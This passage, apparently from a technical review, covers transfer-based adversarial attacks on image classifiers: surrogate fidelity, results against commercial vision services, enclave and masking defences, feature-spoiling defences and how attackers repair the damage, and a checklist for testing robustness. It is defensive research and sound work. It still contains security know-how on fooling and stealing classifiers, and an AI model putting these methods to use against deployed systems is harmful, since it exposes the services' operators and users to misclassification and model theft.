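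Sharing the target's architecture isn't enough. Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18 surrogate with no weight information also shared it, but was trained on less than 8% of the training data, and attacks built with it left the target with 62.6% accuracy. The two teams' attack settings may have differed, but the gap in their results is large enough to suggest that the training data mattered at least as much as the architecture.

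Maia and colleagues' results also show that similarity can't fully explain transfer. Attacks crafted on VGG-11 fooled AlexNet 40.0% of the time, but attacks crafted on AlexNet fooled VGG-11 only 11.6% of the time. Label agreement is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. VGG-11 misclassifies about 11% of ordinary images, so if the success rate includes those images, the AlexNet attacks had almost no effect.

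### Worse classifiers as better surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved a version after every epoch. They then compared attacks crafted on intermediate versions with attacks crafted on the version with the lowest validation loss, which is the one most people would keep. The surrogates had no contact with the targets. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, a 20-step attack at ε = 0.05 gave these robust accuracies:

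| Target | Best intermediate surrogate | Fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.2% | 22.4% |
| SENet18 | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 35.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.1% | 21.6% |

Adversarial examples made on the intermediate ResNet18 fooled GoogLeNet more often than those made on the fully trained ResNet18 fooled another ResNet18. Miller and Vosoughi don't report label agreement, but a surrogate with a higher validation loss probably agreed with the targets somewhat less.

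In a test between two ResNet18s, the best surrogates were undertrained but had still completed 20 to 40 epochs. Their gradients became much more similar to the targets' just after epoch 30, when the training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after seeing the results, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. But for each attack except one, the same epoch worked best on all the targets, so an attacker could find it by practising on other models.

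The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. Attacks from an intermediate DenseNet121 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for the fully trained version, but MobileNetV2 showed no consistent gain as a surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi explain the pattern by how closely the surrogate's gradients match the target's and by the curvature of the surrogate's loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes. Gradient similarity can't be the full explanation, because it often stayed high late in training while the attacks got weaker. Curvature had risen by then, and for MobileNetV2 it had no low point in the middle of training. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks from surrogates with irregular loss surfaces transfer badly.

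Later work supports the idea that the best classifier isn't always the best surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples, with or without clean photos. The study crafted attacks at ε = 16/255 on four architectures, each trained both ways, and tested them on larger networks with 2,000 ImageNet photos. The adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks, although they classified only 59% to 65% of clean photos correctly. Ordinary targets kept an average accuracy of 32.9% against the ordinary surrogates and 26.6% against the adversarially trained ones, and the gap was much wider for adversarially trained targets.

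Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. In their example images, the adversarially trained network relied on parts of an ostrich such as its head and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background, but a few images can't establish the cause. They also found that attacks made on some ordinary surrogates transferred well to close relatives, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, so resemblance to the target still helped.

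### Closeness to one model and success on many

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) tests the effect of closeness more directly. Chen, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a surrogate for one epoch to match the outputs of another network, which they call the witness, for the whole image and for separate regions, on both clean and adversarial images. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16/255. Before tuning, its average attack success rate on the nine other networks was 42.2%.

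| Witness | Cosine between class scores, before → after | Success on the witness, before → after | Average success on nine targets after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (itself) | 1.000 → 0.995 | 99.9% → 100% | 58.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.057 → 0.115 | 55.1% → 94.6% | 75.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.053 → 0.141 | 9.4% → 24.3% | 63.9% |
| Swin-B | 0.035 → 0.045 | 33.0% → 41.9% | 57.5% |

Tuning ResNet-50 towards its own original outputs gained almost 17 points. There was nothing new to imitate, so the gain must have come from the extra training on regions and adversarial images. The surrogate came to resemble ViT-B most, but ViT-B wasn't the most helpful witness.

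Imitating a network wasn't always the best way to attack it. The surrogate tuned towards DenseNet-121 fooled ViT-B 30.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the one tuned towards ViT-B itself. Against Swin-B, the rates were 64.2% for the DenseNet-tuned surrogate and 41.9% for the Swin-tuned one. These results show that tuning a surrogate slightly towards its target can help an attack less than improving the surrogate generally. They don't show how a close copy of ViT-B would do, because the tuning lasted only one epoch and the cosines stayed low.

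Chen and colleagues also tested an earlier method that matches only the final outputs, and it sometimes did harm. When they used it to tune a DenseNet-121 towards Swin-B, average success on the nine other networks fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The full method raised it to 67.3%. (These averages come from the individual results, because the printed ones for this surrogate include its success on itself and leave out ResNet-50.)

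The surrogate can matter much less under some attacks. When the attack combined four techniques designed to improve transfer, the untuned ResNet-50 averaged 86.2% and the one tuned towards ViT-B averaged 88.2%, a gap of two points, compared with 22 under the basic attack.

A simple model reconciles these results with the evidence for fidelity. In this model, each network's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all networks for the task share and a part of length 2 specific to that network, and all these parts are perpendicular. There are then two ways to improve on an independently trained surrogate, which are to remove its specific part or to replace that part with most of the target's.

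| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine with the chosen target | Cosine with any other target |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part + its own part | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shared part only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shared part + 80% of the chosen target's part | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Undertraining and adversarial training seem to improve transfer by producing a surrogate with fewer quirks. Copying a target can bring the surrogate much closer to that target but helps little against others. When the attack may make large changes to an image (large ε), a cosine of 0.45 can be enough to fool the target on nearly every image, so the general surrogate looks as good as the copy. The copy's advantage should be clearest when ε is small.

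The last row is the relevant one for someone testing one particular classifier. Studies that average over many unrelated targets aren't evidence against fidelity to a single target. The two approaches might also work together, since a surrogate trained on the target's features could still have quirks of its own. None of these studies trained a surrogate on the target's features and then compared early and late versions of it. A tester can do this with little extra effort by saving the surrogate at several epochs and running the same attack from each.

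### What agreement on clean images leaves out

In experiments by Rakin and colleagues, the surrogate that agreed most often with its target produced the weakest attacks. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photos, the surrogate agreed with the target on 98.8% of images, but its attacks left the target with 43.5% accuracy. Attacks on the CIFAR-100 target reduced its accuracy to 6.6%, even though agreement was only 64.1%.

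One suggested explanation is that the larger traffic-sign images gave the attack more space to search and made transfer harder. But image size doesn't prevent an attack, since the same attack with full access cut accuracy on those images to 4.3%. A simpler reason to distrust the 98.8% agreement is that the networks' accuracy almost guaranteed it. The target was right on 99.05% of images and the surrogate on 99.57%, so they had to agree on at least 98.62%. The actual agreement was barely higher, which means the two networks made mostly different mistakes. On an easy task, agreement mainly reflects the accuracy of both networks.

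A surrogate and its target can agree on every photo and still respond in opposite ways to an attack. Suppose each photo consists of two numbers, where x₁ is always 10 or −10 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The target answers "bicycle" when x₁ + 5x₂ is positive, and the surrogate does so when x₁ − 5x₂ is positive. They agree on every photo because 5x₂ is always smaller in size than x₁. If an attack can change each number by up to ε = 2, attacking the surrogate moves the photo (10, 0) to (8, 2). The surrogate's score falls from 10 to −2 and its answer changes, but the target's score rises from 10 to 18. The target is as fragile as the surrogate, since moving the photo to (8, −2) would have changed its answer.

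In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) studied images close to the boundary between classes. They trained 102 copies of VGG19 on the same CIFAR-10 data, changing only the random starting weights. Two copies served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 photos, they crafted 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate, using matching attack settings, and checked whether the two surrogates' matching examples had the same effect on the targets.

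The outcome was the same for both surrogates in 80% of cases, but most of this agreement came from examples that failed with both. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the failures, agreement fell to 27%. Their description doesn't make entirely clear what they excluded, but a figure this far below 50% suggests that they removed only the cases in which both examples failed. On that reading, each surrogate fooled a given target about 17% of the time, and two unrelated surrogates would have agreed in about 10% of the remaining cases. The surrogates therefore shared more successes than expected by chance, but still not many.

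Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target, and that transfer attacks are little threat to systems where one failure would have serious consequences for the attacker. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Its attack follows the surrogate's decision boundary and produces images just past it, so a small difference between two networks' boundaries is enough to make an example fail. Miller and Vosoughi's attack pushed images as far as the bound allowed, and their targets classified only 2% to 6% of them correctly. None of Katzir and Elovici's surrogates had learned from a target's outputs or features, so we can't infer from their study how predictable attacks from a close copy would be.

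Attack success can also vary widely between images, which an average doesn't show. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the success of Katzir and Elovici's examples had a standard deviation of 0.18 overall but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image, because some images were easier to attack than others. A small or hand-picked set of images could therefore give a very different success rate, even with the same surrogate and target.

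### Results on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method on 200 photos each. For object recognition, they trained the surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photos in ten classes. Some surrogates started from networks already trained on all of ImageNet.

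These pretrained surrogates were about 5% more accurate. With pretraining, the share of images that the services misclassified fell by 1.8 percentage points, but the share for which a service returned the surrogate's wrong label rose by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues had expected both shares to rise, because they reasoned that more accurate surrogates would resemble the services more closely. They concluded that "surrogate similarity" explains transfer poorly, at least when it is judged by accuracy.

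That is a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but it is little evidence about copies, because the surrogates were never trained to imitate the services' answers. The surrogates also varied over a narrow range. In the regression for untargeted attacks on object photos, differences between the services accounted for 64.5% of the variation in success. Pretraining and changes to the training data added 1.1 percentage points, and the choice of attack added 24.3.

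Mao and colleagues' test with random noise is another reason for caution. They randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at every pixel value until the surrogate made a mistake, then sent the result to the services. Google got 39.1% of these images wrong, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. According to the regression, FGSM, one of the two best methods, did worse than the noise on all four services, averaging about 31% on Google. If gradients from these surrogates were no more effective than noise, the study couldn't have detected much benefit from better ones.

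Other studies support some of Mao and colleagues' findings more than others. Mao and colleagues found that success on the services rose almost linearly with the surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer, measured by the gap between its top two probabilities. This helps explain why Katzir and Elovici's examples, which barely crossed the boundary, were so unreliable. Mao and colleagues also found that the attack method had a large effect, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' 2025 results. But adversarial training of the surrogate changed their success on object photos by only about one point, whereas Awad and colleagues later found a clear benefit with research models. Nobody has settled whether that benefit extends to commercial services.

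### Targeted and untargeted transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. With ten classes, an untargeted attack can cross into any of nine wrong regions and a targeted attack into only one, so the targeted attack depends more on the details of the classifier's boundaries.

Katzir and Elovici measured both, as did Mao and colleagues. Both groups counted an example as a targeted success if the target classifier gave the same wrong class as the surrogate. This is easier than producing a class the attacker chose in advance, because the surrogate's most likely mistake also counts.

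| Target | Any wrong answer | Surrogate's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 networks for handwritten digits | 8% | 2% |
| 100 VGG19 networks for CIFAR-10 | 36% | 23% |
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Targeted transfer was rarer than untargeted transfer on every service except Alibaba's. The services return several labels, so a reply can contain both the correct label and the surrogate's wrong one. Mao and colleagues count such a reply as a targeted success but not as an error, so the targeted rate can exceed the untargeted rate. The ranking of the services also depends on the type of attack. Baidu was the second easiest to fool but the least likely to return the surrogate's wrong label.

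This comparison also found the opposite effects of pretraining. Mao and colleagues hypothesize that a more accurate surrogate better captures which direction leads towards a given class, even if its boundaries are in different places from the target's. Their second task, classifying faces as male or female, couldn't test this because each face has only one wrong label. On that task, pretraining raised success by one to two points for both sexes.

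Surrogates that had never learned from the target reached untargeted success rates above 90% in several of these studies, so a high untargeted rate doesn't show that a copy is faithful. A targeted test is better evidence that a surrogate has captured something specific to its target. Miller and Vosoughi, Chen and colleagues, and Awad and colleagues measured only untargeted attacks. Rakin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report label agreement but also counted any error as a success, so neither study shows whether closer agreement improves targeted attacks. The best evidence that imitation helps targeted attacks is still Phan and colleagues' work on camera processors.

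## Protecting the hidden layers and checking the protection

A surrogate front learns from pairs of inputs and the features that the hidden layers produce from them, so a defender can withhold either the inputs or the features, or distort the features. Alternatively, the defender can assume that someone will imitate the front anyway, and train a classifier that resists attacks even when the attacker's gradient is correct.

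### Keeping inputs and features apart

Encrypting the link between camera and server hides the features from an eavesdropper and adds little overhead. An attacker who still sees the returned class can train on that, but in Rossolini, Brau and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded about 95% of the time with the features and 60% or less without them. With ordinary encryption the server decrypts the features, so it doesn't stop a server operator who also owns one of the cameras. Stopping the operator requires computing on encrypted features, which is far slower.

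An enclave has a similar gap, because the layers next to the shielded ones run in ordinary memory. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *TBNet*, point out that an attacker who controls the device can record what enters and leaves a shielded block and train substitute layers on those pairs. They don't run this attack, but their design prevents it by letting data flow only into the enclave:

1. Put the original network in ordinary memory and a second network with the same architecture in the enclave.
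2. Run each image through both. After every layer, send the outside network's features into the enclave, which adds them to its own and passes the sum to its next layer. Only the final prediction comes out.
3. Train the two networks together, then repeatedly remove the least important 10% of channels from both and retrain.
4. Return the outside network to its state before the last round of removal, so that its architecture doesn't reveal the one in the enclave.

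On CIFAR-10, a protected VGG18 classified 90.72% of images correctly, compared with 91.29% for the original. An attacker who copied the network outside the enclave and used it alone got 69.80%. Inference on a Raspberry Pi took 1.96 seconds, down from 2.40 seconds with the whole network in the enclave, and protected memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.45. The protection is weaker against an attacker with plenty of data. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who retrained the outside network on the full training set reached 65.59% accuracy, less than three points below the protected model.

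One-way flow is possible here because the enclave contains the end of the network, whereas a design that shields only the first layers has to release their features. TBNet also lets the attacker read all the weights of a related network. Liu and colleagues tested whether that network was worth stealing, but not whether adversarial examples made on it would transfer. This is worth testing because Rakin and colleagues found that partial knowledge of the weights made transfer attacks much stronger.

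Masking is another option when values have to leave the enclave. In Zheng, Li and Ding's *MirageNet* (2026), the enclave adds random numbers m to a layer's input z before passing it to the graphics chip, and later subtracts their effect. For a convolution with weights W, this works because

W∗(z + m) − W∗m = W∗z

An activation such as ReLU breaks this equality, so the values have to return to the enclave after each convolution. The graphics chip also receives disguised weights, which the enclave corrects for.

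Each input needs a new mask. If two inputs share a mask, subtracting one masked array from the other removes it and leaves the true difference between the features. An attacker could train a surrogate on such differences and learn the front up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the Jacobian. The published algorithms are unclear about whether masks are reused. The preparation step computes the correction for one mask, while the inference step draws a new mask for every input but subtracts the stored correction. A reviewer should ask whether the real system reuses one mask or draws a new one for each input.

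### How much partial shielding leaks

*TEESlice* measured how well partial shielding works against an attacker who has public pretrained models and can query the target on inputs numbering less than 1% of its training set. Li and colleagues sorted published schemes into five groups by what the enclave holds (early layers, middle layers, late layers, the largest weights or the non-linear operations) and attacked one scheme from each group.

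Stolen copies of the partly shielded models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, compared with 4.57 times for copies of an unshielded model. The best scheme therefore provided only about a fifth of the protection of full shielding, and the worst provided almost none. For membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, the corresponding ratios were 1.16 to 1.36 with partial shielding and 1.37 without shielding.

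Li and colleagues attribute the problem to designers training a model on private data before dividing it, by which time private information has spread through all the weights. They instead leave a public pretrained network outside the enclave and train small private additions to run inside, which takes about a tenth of the computation of other partial schemes. Neither of their tests involves adversarial examples, and protecting private information may conflict with preventing such attacks. The public network contains no private information to steal, but an attacker can use it to compute exact derivatives for much of the calculation.

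Full shielding avoids this problem but is slower, though some graphics chips now have their own protected mode. One of them, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while an ordinary high-end card cost less than $2,000.

### Spoiling the features

If the features have to be visible, the defender can make them less informative. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of doing this for image encoders that customers pay to query. One sets all but the k largest features to zero, and another rounds the features. The third, poisoning, adds a change computed to increase the copy's training loss. For an encoder with 512 features, pretrained on CIFAR-10, the table shows the accuracy of traffic-sign classifiers built on the original encoder and on the stolen copy.

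| Defence | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| Keep the 100 largest features | 78.07% | 78.66% |
| Keep the 10 largest features | 56.59% | 61.39% |
| Round to two decimals | 80.50% | 79.08% |
| Round to one decimal | 72.87% | 77.05% |
| Poison, total length up to 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% |
| Poison, total length up to 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% |
| Poison, up to 0.05 per feature | 70.75% | 56.52% |

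Dropping or rounding features hurt honest customers at least as much as the thief. Liu and colleagues conclude the same about poisoning, though one row of the table is more favorable. With poisoning of length up to 3, the copy lost eight points and the original lost none. But on their other two encoders, the same setting hurt the original slightly more than the copy. The favorable result also relied on the defender knowing the thief's training settings.

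In split inference, the tail is the legitimate user of the features, so it has to work with whatever the defender does to them. Random noise hurts the tail more than the surrogate, because the tail must classify each image from a single noisy array, while a surrogate trained on thousands of image-feature pairs largely averages the noise out.

Rounding the features to one decimal place adds an error with a variance of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. If the features have a variance of 1, this raises the normalised MSE by less than 0.001. Rounding also removes the hidden layers' usable gradient, but a smooth surrogate supplies one.

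An attacker can also try to undo the damage before training. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this as follows:

1. Train many encoders on public data (128 by default) and apply each known defence to their outputs.
2. For each defence, train a classifier to recognise it from the features.
3. For each defence, train a second network to turn spoiled features back into the clean ones, which the attacker has because these encoders are their own.
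4. Query the target, identify the defence, repair the features, and train the copy on the repaired version.

The researchers added repair to the StolenEncoder attack and two others. For a CIFAR-10 encoder, repair raised the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copy from 63.55% to 76.12% when the defender kept only the largest features, from 64.57% to 77.23% with rounding, and from 62.33% to 78.59% with noise. The largest gain, 24.63 points, was for a simpler attack on a handwritten-digit encoder defended with both rounding and noise. Repair networks that had not been trained on the defence in use still improved StolenEncoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 12 points. Training the repair networks took four to nine hours, and the attacker can reuse them on other targets.

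These tests used ordinary Gaussian noise, so the computed poisoning that gave the one promising row above remains untested against repair. Because Ren and colleagues list accuracies only for defended encoders, it is impossible to tell how much of the damage they undid. Like StolenEncoder, they measured how useful the copies were for classification, not whether attacks crafted on the copies transferred.

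### Making the classifier itself robust

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself less sensitive to small changes in the input, so it doesn't depend on hiding anything. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested such classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photos with ε = 4/255. The attacks included BASES and TREMBA, which use both surrogates and queries to the target, and Square, which uses only queries. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks with full access to the target. The table shows attack success rates, and those for BASES and TREMBA are for attacks using ordinary surrogates.

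| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Strongly defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Even the simple form of adversarial training defeated nearly all the surrogate-based attacks. But testing the middle classifier only with surrogates would have exposed about a twelfth of the failures that AutoAttack exposed.

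Part of the gap came from the choice of surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained surrogates, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. On the ordinary ResNet-50, adding such surrogates lowered its success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. They also measured the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 photos and found that robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' account of transfer.

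None of these surrogates had learned from the target's features. A tester who has input-output pairs from a robust classifier's early layers, along with its real later layers, would start with much better information. The low transfer rates don't apply to that case, so the AutoAttack figures are the safer guide.

Making a classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Among the models that Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) collected for *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 94.02% accuracy and defended ones 87.72%. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. The two groups contain different architectures, so training methods may not explain the whole difference.

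### What secrecy adds

Fenaux and colleagues used these models to measure the effect of secrecy. The defender kept secret whether the deployed model was defended, and the attacker had to choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate. The table gives the target's average error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a transfer attack that adds momentum to its steps.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
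|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces which model it will deploy, the attacker picks the matching surrogate, and the defender's best option is the defended model, with an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret, the attacker can't be sure which surrogate matches. The defender can then lower the expected error rate slightly, to 36.07%, by deploying the undefended model 21.53% of the time.

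Secrecy therefore adds 0.34 percentage points of protection here, while defending the model adds almost 22. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. This is true in their model, but the harm is small. Hiding a front's weights withholds far more than one yes-or-no fact, so it could help more, but only an attack test on that system can measure the benefit.

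*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for a secret that a defence may reasonably rely on. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. The weights of a hidden front meet neither very well, because replacing them means retraining the network and updating every device, and a surrogate trained on queries reproduces much of what they do. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtraction, and a reused mask has the same flaw.

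### What a reviewer should ask for

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts to it. A test with full access also covers attackers who have less, but a failed attack with limited access proves little about stronger ones. For a classifier with hidden early layers, a reviewer should ask for the following results on the same images and at the same ε, along with a statement of which values the attacker can read and whether the attacker can choose the inputs:

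1. **An untrained stand-in.** The identity function, where the shapes allow it, is the obvious choice, since it beat trained networks against random image transforms. The tester should run random noise within ε alongside it.
2. **A trained surrogate.** The tester should train it on real pairs, including perturbed inputs, and retrain it on images from its own attacks. Pelta's high robust accuracy came from a test with a random stand-in, which is no substitute for this.
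3. **An attack with exact gradients.** The owner has the front's weights and can run it without revealing them. It serves as the upper limit for the surrogate's attack. If the front contains rounding or a similar step, the owner has to replace that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, or the limit will be far too low.
4. **A query-only attack.** Square changes random patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, so a useless gradient can't mislead it. It needs class scores. If the target returns only labels, SignFlip, which flips the signs of random parts of the perturbation, is an alternative.
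5. **Three kinds of fidelity.** The report should give the normalised feature error, the label agreement and the gradient alignment for the same surrogate, on clean images and on images from partway through the attack.

The attack code also needs to be tested, which can be done by setting ε = 0.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to roughly chance. The table lists common patterns in these results and, for each, the explanation to investigate first.

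| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Random stand-in fails, trained surrogate succeeds | Outsiders can imitate the hidden layers, and the first test was too weak |
| Trained surrogate does worse than the identity | The surrogate's derivatives are wrong, perhaps because its receptive field is too narrow |
| Trained surrogate fails, exact gradients succeed | The classifier is fragile and the surrogate is poor |
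| Exact gradients fail, query-only attack succeeds | Some step in the network gives no usable gradient |
| Low feature error, poor gradient alignment | The training inputs lacked the small changes that the attack makes |
| High label agreement on photos, low agreement under attack | The surrogate is accurate only near ordinary photos |
| Loss rises on the surrogate but not on the target | The imitated features have drifted away from the real ones |
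| Random noise does as much damage as the attack | ε is too large, or the gradient is uninformative |
| Every attack fails, even at ε = 0.5 | The attack code has a bug |
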